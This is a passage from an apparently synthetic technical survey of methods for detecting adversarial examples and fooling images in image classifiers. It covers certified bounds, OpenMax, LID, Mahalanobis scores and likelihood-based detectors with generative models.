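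Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Few of their designers had reported robust risk with detection, so Tramèr often calculated an upper bound by adding three rates: the share of natural images the detector rejects, the share of adversarial examples it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Adding the rates may count an image twice, so the implied accuracy could be higher.

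Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than the best known, by margins of 2 to 74 percentage points. The largest margin was for an MNIST detector tested with perturbations of up to 8.9 in L2 distance, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. With perturbations that large, an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as estimates for the worst possible attack. The audit therefore shows that the results are unlikely to hold against every attack of the same size, not that the original measurements were wrong. Adaptive attacks later broke several of these detectors.

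For example, the results of a detector by Miller and colleagues amount to a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a slow classifier exists with a robust accuracy of 75% against perturbations of up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that distance.

Classifiers have improved since then. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, most often with an L∞ limit of 8/255 (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by such tests. In its list, the best model from 2021 has a robust accuracy of 66.56% at that limit, and the best overall has 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets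 Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) reached 74.97% at that limit and 86.06% at an L2 distance of 0.5.

These figures can settle some of the comparisons, because a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. The table applies this to five of the CIFAR-10 detectors, which are by Miller and colleagues; Yin and colleagues; Li, Bradshaw and Sharma; Roth and colleagues; and Lee and colleagues (the Mahalanobis score).

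| Detector | Half the tested distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier in the audit | Limit from newer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 1.45 | 75% | 30% | 86.06%, too loose to decide |
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 0.85 | 90% | 66% | 86.06% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 10/255 | 81% | 59% | 74.97% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 13/255 | 80% | 44% | 74.97% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 4/255 | 66% | 79% | Not needed |

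The detectors in the second, third and fourth rows still imply classifiers better than any of these. It is unclear whether the detector by Miller and colleagues does too, because RobustBench ranks L2 results only at 0.5, the only L2 distance that Wu and colleagues tested. To match what that detector implies, however, classifiers would have to improve by 45 points at 1.45, and the best result at the L∞ limit of 8/255 has risen by only about 8 points since 2021. The detector by Roth and colleagues never implied an unusually good classifier.

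### Guarantees close to the data

Some classifiers and detectors are mathematically certified to resist every attack up to a certain size, so their results don't depend on the skill of the attacker. Tramèr found that certified results fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr considers this comparison less meaningful than the audit because unlimited computing time clearly helps with certification, since one could then check every input within the limit.

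Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label appears with a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified distance is 1.16. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

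Certifying large distances requires strong noise, which lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, and proves that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified ball. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

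A certified classifier also gives a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's converse. The detector rejects any input whose certified distance is below some value r. This makes it robust up to a distance of 2r around every photograph that the classifier labels correctly with a certified distance of at least r.

### Why the reduction leaves out fooling images

Neither the theorem nor its converse covers fooling images, though this is an inference from Tramèr's definitions rather than one of the results. Each error rate is an average over natural images, and the robust error rates also consider inputs within ε of those images. In the audit, ε was at most 4.0 in L2 distance for CIFAR-10, whereas uniform noise is typically at least 16 from any photograph. Rejecting all uniform noise therefore wouldn't lower a detector's robust risk, which could be zero even if the detector accepted every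 such image with 99.99% confidence.

A larger ε would not fix this. Photographs of different classes are often closer to each other than to static, so balls large enough to reach static would often contain photographs of other classes. No detector can be robust on two such photographs at once, since labelling one correctly counts as an error in the ball around the other. The construction also takes the correct label from the natural image at the centre of each ball, and static has no correct label. An excellent result on static therefore doesn't imply a breakthrough in robust classification, so the audit gives no reason to distrust it.

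## Tests of detectors that measure distance in a network's features

Between 2015 and 2018, four groups built and tested detectors that compare an input's features with those of the training images. Only the earliest group ran large-scale tests on fooling images, and it did not measure how its detector performed on adversarial examples.

### OpenMax and the "unknown" class

A softmax classifier has to divide all of its probability among the classes it was trained on. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaced AlexNet's softmax layer with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network. Bendale and Boult did not train OpenMax on fooling images, but they used some photographs from outside the training classes to choose its settings.

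Their method compares the full list of 1,000 logits, which they call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logit for "hammerhead", but also those for other sharks, whales and large fish, while "baseball" stays low. A fooling image only needs one logit to be far ahead, and the search that produced it had no reason to reproduce the rest of the pattern. OpenMax measures the mismatch in five steps:

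1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. This gives the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images is from the mean, using a mixture of straight-line distance and angle. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve turns any distance into a probability w that an input is too far away to belong to the class.
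3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and find w for each. Multiply the logit of the class in rank i by 1 − w · (10 − i)/10. The top class can lose up to 90% of its logit, and the tenth loses nothing.
4. Add up everything removed in step 3 and use the total as the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all 1,001 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

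(The published formula has 1 − w where w should be. This is apparently a slip, since it would penalise the most typical images.)

Suppose a fooling image has a "baseball" logit of 10 and a w of 0.9. The logit falls by 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 to 1.9, which is below the "unknown" logit of at least 8.1. For a real baseball with the same initial logit and a w of 0.05, the logit falls by only 0.45.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories the network had not been trained on, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than plain softmax, which rejects nothing. The network, AlexNet, labels about 57% of the validation photographs correctly, so these figures imply that OpenMax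 was right on about 48% of the whole set.

The totals combine fooling images with photographs of new categories. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax was much better at rejecting the fooling images than the new categories, because many of the new categories closely resemble a known one. For example, OpenMax labelled a subway train "streetcar". Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more fooling images, but also more real photographs.

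They expected the result for adversarial examples to depend on the attacker's target. When they altered a photograph of a hammerhead so that AlexNet labelled it "scuba diver", OpenMax rejected it. After a slight blur, OpenMax labelled the picture "hammerhead" with a probability of 79%. But if the target were "great white shark", whose mean activation vector is close to that of the hammerhead, OpenMax would accept the image. They left adversarial examples out of the 80,000 images because the choice of targets would have decided the outcome. Images altered to match a randomly chosen class are mostly easy to catch because the two classes are usually far apart, but images altered to match one of the nearest classes are harder to catch.

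Bendale and Boult hoped that any image with the right pattern for a class across all 1,000 logits would also look like that class to people. Sabour and colleagues' altered photographs are evidence against this. Their features nearly match those of an unrelated photograph, so their logits should nearly match too. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax accepts inputs only within a limited region, but that region is in the space of logits, so an image far from every photograph in pixel space can still fall inside it.

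### Density around an input

Later groups concentrated on adversarial examples, and most of them used attacks from the same short list. Besides the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), these were:

- the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and can either stop when the label changes or continue well beyond that point
- the saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount
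- DeepFool, which uses geometry to look for the closest adversarial example
- the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which uses an optimiser to find a small perturbation and lets the attacker choose how far the wrong class's logit must lead

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that each class occupies its own part of the manifold. An altered image can then be in one of three positions:

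- far from the part that belongs to its new, wrong class
- close to that part but far from the decision boundary, for example in a pocket that the part surrounds
- close to that part and also close to the decision boundary

An estimate of density should expose an image that is far from its new class. Feinman and colleagues made this estimate in the feature space of the last hidden layer. If φ(x) stands for the features of x, the density is

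K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images of the class that the network predicts for x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, an image at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes only 0.02. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, it blurs the edge of the class.

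Density is less useful for images near the wrong class, so the detector also measures uncertainty. It runs the network 50 times on each image, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the output varies. This should expose images near the decision boundary. An adversarial image is hardest to detect when it is close to normal images of the wrong class and the network's output is also stable.

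On CIFAR-10, density was lower than for the original photograph in 92.4% of CW examples and 70.1% of FGSM examples. When BIM continued well past the decision boundary, density fell for 98.8% of images but uncertainty rose for only 4.0%, because the network's outputs vary less far inside the wrong class's region than they do for a real photograph.

A detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, so Feinman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the two measures. It had to separate adversarial examples from both clean images and images with random noise of the same size. Including noisy images makes this a better test than using clean images alone, because a detector that reacted to any disturbance would do badly. The AUROC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

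### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have equally dense neighbourhoods with very different shapes. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an artificial example in which a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The normal point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions.

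Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this difference by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a five-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 32. If an input has 32 times as many neighbours within twice the distance, the data around it are therefore about five-dimensional. Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

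LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are all at similar distances, as expected in a space of many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is near its surface. In the artificial example, the LID is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

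"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" proposes that an adversarial example has a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because it lies just off the data manifold, where its nearest neighbours come from several classes and so from several directions. Its detector computes the LID at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 random training images, and a simple classifier combines the values. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 98.9% for CW examples and 82.4% for FGSM examples, compared with 91.4% and 64.9% for kernel density alone.

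Ma and colleagues also trained the detector on FGSM examples alone, and it still reached an AUROC of 82% to 93% on the other attacks. In the same test, a detector based on dropout uncertainty had an AUROC of only 2.65% on BIM examples well past the decision boundary, which means it almost always ranked them as more normal than real photographs.

These results don't hold for every fixed attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied how far the CW attack must raise the wrong class's logit above all the others. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 89% of the examples at the lowest setting. It caught only 43% when the required margin was 20, even after training on examples made at that setting. When trained on a mixture of settings, it caught less than 45% at every one of them.

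Adversarial examples made with a different network were also hard to detect. Lu and colleagues generated them for MNIST with the elastic-net attack, which is related to CW but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At the highest setting, the target network labelled fewer than 2% of them correctly, and the detector caught 31%. At least two thirds therefore fooled the network and evaded the detector, even though the attack did not take the detector into account.

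### The Mahalanobis score

Kernel density and LID rely on ordinary straight-line distance, which treats every direction in feature space alike. Lee and colleagues instead derive their measure from a statistical model of the features. They assume that the features f of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The log of the density of class c is then

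−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) + constant

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + constant

The term −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. This leaves a linear function of f for each class, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a bias of −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c plus the log of the class's frequency. Applying softmax to these functions gives the class probabilities, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

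Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained classifier may follow such Gaussians. The softmax formula is some evidence for this, but not proof, because other distributions lead to the same formula. The term that cancels helps to determine how far an input is from all of the classes, but confidence leaves it out because it has no effect on the class probabilities.

Their score keeps this term. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

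D(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The means and the covariance come from the training images' features, so the network needs no retraining. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input shifted from the mean by (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, and one shifted by (0, 1) scores 1²/0.25 = 4. The second input is half as far from the mean but is the greater outlier, because normal images hardly vary in that direction.

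To check the model, they classified images by the nearest mean under this distance. On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer ResNet was 94.1% accurate this way and 93.6% with softmax. On ImageNet, a deeper ResNet reached 73.5%, compared with 75.7% for softmax.

They also added two refinements. One changes the input image slightly to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean, which in their tests separated normal images from outliers more clearly. The other computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. The table shows the effect of each for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers and a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN is an earlier detector that uses softmax confidence with temperature scaling and a similar adjustment to the image.

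| Score | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with adjusted image | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The distance alone did worse than ODIN, so the refinements provided much of the detector's advantage. With both refinements, the detector rejected between 82.5% and 100% of outliers across 18 combinations of network, training set and outlier set.

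For adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID and with a combination of kernel density and softmax confidence. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| LID | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
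| Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM only | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that their detector catches 95.8% of CW examples while accepting 95% of normal images. Their results section gives the same figure as an AUROC, and the two measures can differ a great deal. In one of their tests with house numbers, the AUROC was 95.5% but the rejection rate was only 75.8%. The detector therefore probably catches less than 95.8% of CW examples when it accepts 95% of normal images.

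LID's AUROC on CW examples was 82.2% in Lee and colleagues' test but 98.9% in Ma and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues used a less accurate network and measured LID at every layer, whereas Lee and colleagues measured it only at the end of each block of layers. A detector's score against an attack on one network is evidently a poor guide to its score against the same attack on another.

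Many of the perturbations were also large. The FGSM examples for this ResNet had an average L∞ size of 0.25, eight times the usual limit of 8/255, which makes their near-perfect detection less impressive. The CW examples averaged 0.08.

### Directions in which normal images hardly vary

The Mahalanobis score works well even though its model of the features is unrealistic. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out that a softmax classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, so the classes cannot all have the same covariance. They looked for another explanation using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If yᵢ is an input's deviation along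 component i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Each term can be computed separately, so it is possible to test which components matter. The test used the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers.

| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
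| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.1% |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The first nine components account for about 70% of the variance and contain all the information needed for classification. The other 503 are almost useless for classification, but they detect outliers as well as all 512 do together. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score works for a different reason from the one Lee and colleagues gave, since it relies mainly on information that the classifier hardly uses.

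They confirmed this by replacing the separate class means with a single mean for all images. The AUROC for house numbers was still 93.9%. On adversarial examples, the simpler score usually came close to the original but did worse in some cases, such as DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. Class information is therefore sometimes useful.

A newer detector, MaRS, uses the same pattern. It applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals, the differences between values and their estimates. *MaRS* (2026) reports that the outliers' deviations, relative to normal variance, were 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others.

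The effect also appears in raw pixels. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) computed the principal components of the training images, divided each image's deviation along each component by the standard deviation along that component, and measured how much the results varied across the last components. For CIFAR-10, they used components 2,500 to 3,072. The AUROC was 100% for FGSM examples and 92.8% for an iterative attack.

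This fits the finding that adversarial perturbations mostly point away from the data manifold. But random noise mostly does too, and Hendrycks and Gimpel compared adversarial examples only with clean photographs, so their test does not show that the detector can tell an attack from camera noise. On MNIST, every FGSM example was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean digits. This is probably because some pixels near the edge are black in practically every digit, so any change there amounts to a huge number of standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might get past all of their detectors, and attackers who took such detectors into account later defeated several of them.

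Low-variance directions help to explain why inner layers are useful. A network's later layers can discard details that don't affect the label, and those details may be what makes an input unusual. Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier blocks often gave better separation than those from the final ones, including for DeepFool examples. The best layer depends on the measure as well as the input. LID, for example, separated CW examples from normal images only in the last few layers of Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

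### Tuning on outliers of a known kind

A detector that combines several layers needs a weight for each. Lee and colleagues chose the weights, and the size of the adjustment to the image, using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers from the same collection as the test outliers. Because nobody can supply examples of every kind of outlier in advance, they repeated the tests with FGSM examples in place of the 1,000 outliers. The table shows the share of outliers that the ResNet detectors rejected while accepting 95% of normal images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

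| Training set | Outliers | Tuned on the same kind of outlier | Tuned on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The detector still beat ODIN in all six cases when both were tuned this way, but it became much less accurate on CIFAR-100. Tuning on the wrong photographs can be worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the detector for CIFAR-100 on house numbers and tested it on LSUN, where its AUROC was 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Plain softmax confidence, which needs no tuning, had reached 75.8% on the same pair of data sets in Lee and colleagues' tests. Tuning on LSUN and testing on house numbers gave an AUROC of 92.5%, so the result depends on which outliers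 the designer has for tuning.

### Photographs in place of fooling images

The outliers in these tables are all photographs. A detector that separates house numbers from pictures of animals and vehicles is detecting a change of subject, but static or a nearly blank image may affect the network's features quite differently. Apart from Bendale and Boult's test, there is little direct evidence on fooling images.

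Lee and colleagues made a few fooling images of their own by searching for images with the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance to a chosen CIFAR-10 class. They measured this distance first in the last features alone and then at the end of every block. The images looked like random noise, but the network gave them the chosen label. The full detector still separated them from real photographs better than softmax confidence, ODIN or LID did, and its adjustment to the image helped a great deal. However, a fully successful search would have produced images with smaller distances than real photographs have, so the detector's success may reflect a weak search.

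Later tests found that the Mahalanobis score can miss very simple images. The score also works well with some ImageNet networks and poorly with others, and *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined why. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, a detector using the score with a SwinV2 transformer accepted 58.2% of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes, compared with 31.3% for an older and slightly less accurate transformer.

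They traced the difference to the length (norm) of the feature vector. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their vectors would all have similar lengths, but in the SwinV2 network the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with longer feature vectors got higher outlier scores, whether or not they were outliers. Black or single-colour images produce little activity in the network, so their feature vectors are short and the score often fails to reject them. Many sparse fooling images are black or white except for a few pixels, so the score may miss them for the same reason, although the altered pixels could lengthen their feature vectors.

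Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks and also helped with artificial noise. *MahaVar* (2026) refines the method further by also using the variance of an input's distances to the different classes. According to the paper, this is likely to help most when a network has at least about as many features as classes. The noise and flat colours in Müller and Hein's tests are far from any photograph, but nobody had optimised them to resemble a class in feature space, as an attacker would.

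## Tests of detectors that estimate the probability of an image

A generative model can estimate the probability of an image's pixels, whereas the Mahalanobis score estimates how unusual its features are. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that such a model would expose fooling images. In tests, generative models easily rejected static but often assigned flat, simple pictures a higher probability than real photographs.

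### How a model assigns a likelihood

A PixelCNN is a generative network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. It gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values, and multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives the likelihood of the image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

This product is extremely small, so researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, here called bits per value:

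bits per value = −log₂ p(x) / n

where n is the number of colour values. A value that the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one that it gave a probability of 1/1,000 costs about 10. Guessing evenly among 256 values costs 8 bits each time. A low figure therefore means a predictable image with a high likelihood.

These tests also use flows and variational autoencoders (VAEs). A flow transforms the image reversibly into numbers that should follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The image's likelihood is the density of those numbers, corrected for how much the transformation stretches space. A VAE has an encoder and a decoder, like the generative networks that Stutz and colleagues attacked, and gives a lower bound on the likelihood. With any of these models, the simplest detector rejects images whose likelihood is below a threshold.

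### Adversarial examples under a PixelCNN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and used it to compute the likelihoods of adversarial examples made against a ResNet. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the ResNet, but it gave the adversarial examples systematically lower likelihoods than clean images.

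To turn a likelihood into a test, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the N training images. If T of those have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, then

p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them has a p-value of about 1%. A new image from the training distribution should get a p-value this low about 1% of the time, so the designer can choose the false positive rate in advance. The test worked best on FGSM and BIM examples. DeepFool and CW make smaller changes, and the p-values of their examples were closer to those of clean images.

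The detector also flagged images with random noise. When Song and colleagues changed each value by a random amount of up to 8 steps, 9,874 of 10,000 test images needed more than 4.5 bits per value, compared with 175 of the unaltered images. A threshold of 4.5 would therefore reject almost every noisy image, even though the ResNet still labelled 87.3% of them correctly, down from 92.0% of the unaltered images.

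The noise is so conspicuous because it raises the number of bits needed to encode an image. It shifts each value by one of 17 equally likely amounts, so apart from values that hit black or white, no model can encode the noisy images in fewer than log₂ 17, or 4.09, bits per value on average. Clean test images averaged 3.0. For noise of at most one step, the minimum is only log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, which is well below the clean average. The detector seems to respond largely to the randomness that a perturbation adds, so small perturbations are harder to detect.

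The test also flags only images with unusually low probability. An image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1, the most normal result possible. Song and colleagues noticed that their PixelCNN easily detected changes that lowered an image's likelihood, but not changes that raised it.

They also used the PixelCNN to repair images before classifying them, by searching close to each input for a more probable image. With an ordinary ResNet, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 0% to 46%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a later attack that lowered this accuracy to 9%.

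A related detector uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, found that the discriminator generally scored adversarial examples lower than real images on four data sets. But a discriminator is a classifier and doesn't estimate a likelihood. When the two researchers trained one on two clusters of points, it also gave high scores to regions with no data, the same weakness that makes fooling images possible.

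### House numbers more probable than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow-based model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on other kinds of image. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood for each.

| Images | Bits per value |
|---|---|
| Flat mid-grey | 0.589 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
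| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The model's scores for house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs differ by 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image. It assigns a typical house number a probability about 2 to the power of 3,300 times higher than that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. A threshold low enough to accept the photographs will also accept the flat grey image and nearly all the house numbers.

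This result, now known as the likelihood paradox, also appeared in a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with other data sets. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces or ImageNet pictures. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

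### Low variance, typical sets and complexity

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the paradox by the spread of the pixel values. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a value follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The log of its density at x is a constant minus x²/8. The average x² in the training data is 4, so their average log density is the constant minus 0.5. For new data with the same mean but a variance of 1, the average is the constant minus 0.125. The new data are more probable under the model, even though it has learned the training distribution, because they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest.

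House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less. For a restricted form of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood as

(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the differences in variance for the three colours, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and the α's depend on the network's weights. The squared α's cannot be negative, so house numbers should get the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. The formula relies on an expansion around the average image, which is a crude approximation. It also predicts that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, should raise the likelihood, and this happened for both data sets.

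The idea of a typical set explains how an image can be both highly probable and abnormal. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units away because the region near the origin is so small. The samples form a typical set, a thin shell with moderate density. A point at the origin is an outlier because its density is too high. A flat grey image may have a similar position among photographs.

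A third explanation is that simple images are easy to predict, so almost any model of images, including one trained on something else, needs few bits to encode them. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds the paradox especially strong when the training images are more complex than the outliers. It also reports that partly trained models usually detect outliers at least as well as fully trained ones. But stopping training early can't always fix thresholds on plain likelihood, since in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

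These explanations overlap, and all of them can apply to a well-trained model. Research on the paradox continues. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), for example, uses entropy to address it.

### Smooth fooling images and static

Neither Song and colleagues nor Nalisnick and colleagues tested fooling images, so the conclusions about them here are partly inference. Random pixels measured 15.8 bits per value, which suggests that a likelihood threshold would easily reject evolved fooling images that look like static. The figure for flat grey suggests that the threshold would accept many other fooling images.

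In a nearly blank image like those of Kumano and colleagues, five altered pixels amount to 15 altered values. Even if encoding each of these took an extra 100 bits, the total would rise by only 1,500 bits, or 0.49 bits per value across the image. A flat grey image altered this way would take about 1.1 bits per value, far less than a photograph. The evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues probably also take few bits where they are smooth or repetitive, although sharp edges would take more. A likelihood threshold is therefore most likely to miss the simple fooling images, some of which are closer to photographs in pixel space than static is.

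Researchers have tried many corrections. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five:

- Likelihood ratios (Ren and colleagues, 2019) divide the likelihood by that of a second model, which is meant to capture only general background statistics.
- WAIC (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2019) lowers the score of inputs on which several separately trained models disagree.
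- Typicality tests (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) reject likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low.
- Input complexity (Serrà and colleagues, 2020) compares the likelihood with the size of the image after ordinary compression.
- Likelihood regret (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) measures how much a VAE's likelihood improves when it is adjusted to fit the one image.

A typicality test should reject both extremes in the table, flat grey and random pixels. But if the bits needed for each part simply add up, an image that is about 19% random pixels and 81% flat grey would need roughly 0.19 × 15.8 + 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 3.5 bits per value, the same as an average photograph, so a test that uses only the total would accept it.

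Correcting for input complexity should work better here. A compressed file uses almost no bits for a flat image and about 8 bits per value for random pixels. Subtracting these amounts from the model's bits per value leaves about 0.6 for flat grey, 7.8 for random pixels and 2.0 for the mixture. For photographs the difference should be negative, because common formats such as PNG compress them less well than a model trained on them does. By this estimate, all three artificial images would score higher than photographs. However, the estimate uses averages from one model and does not cover images optimised against the corrected score.

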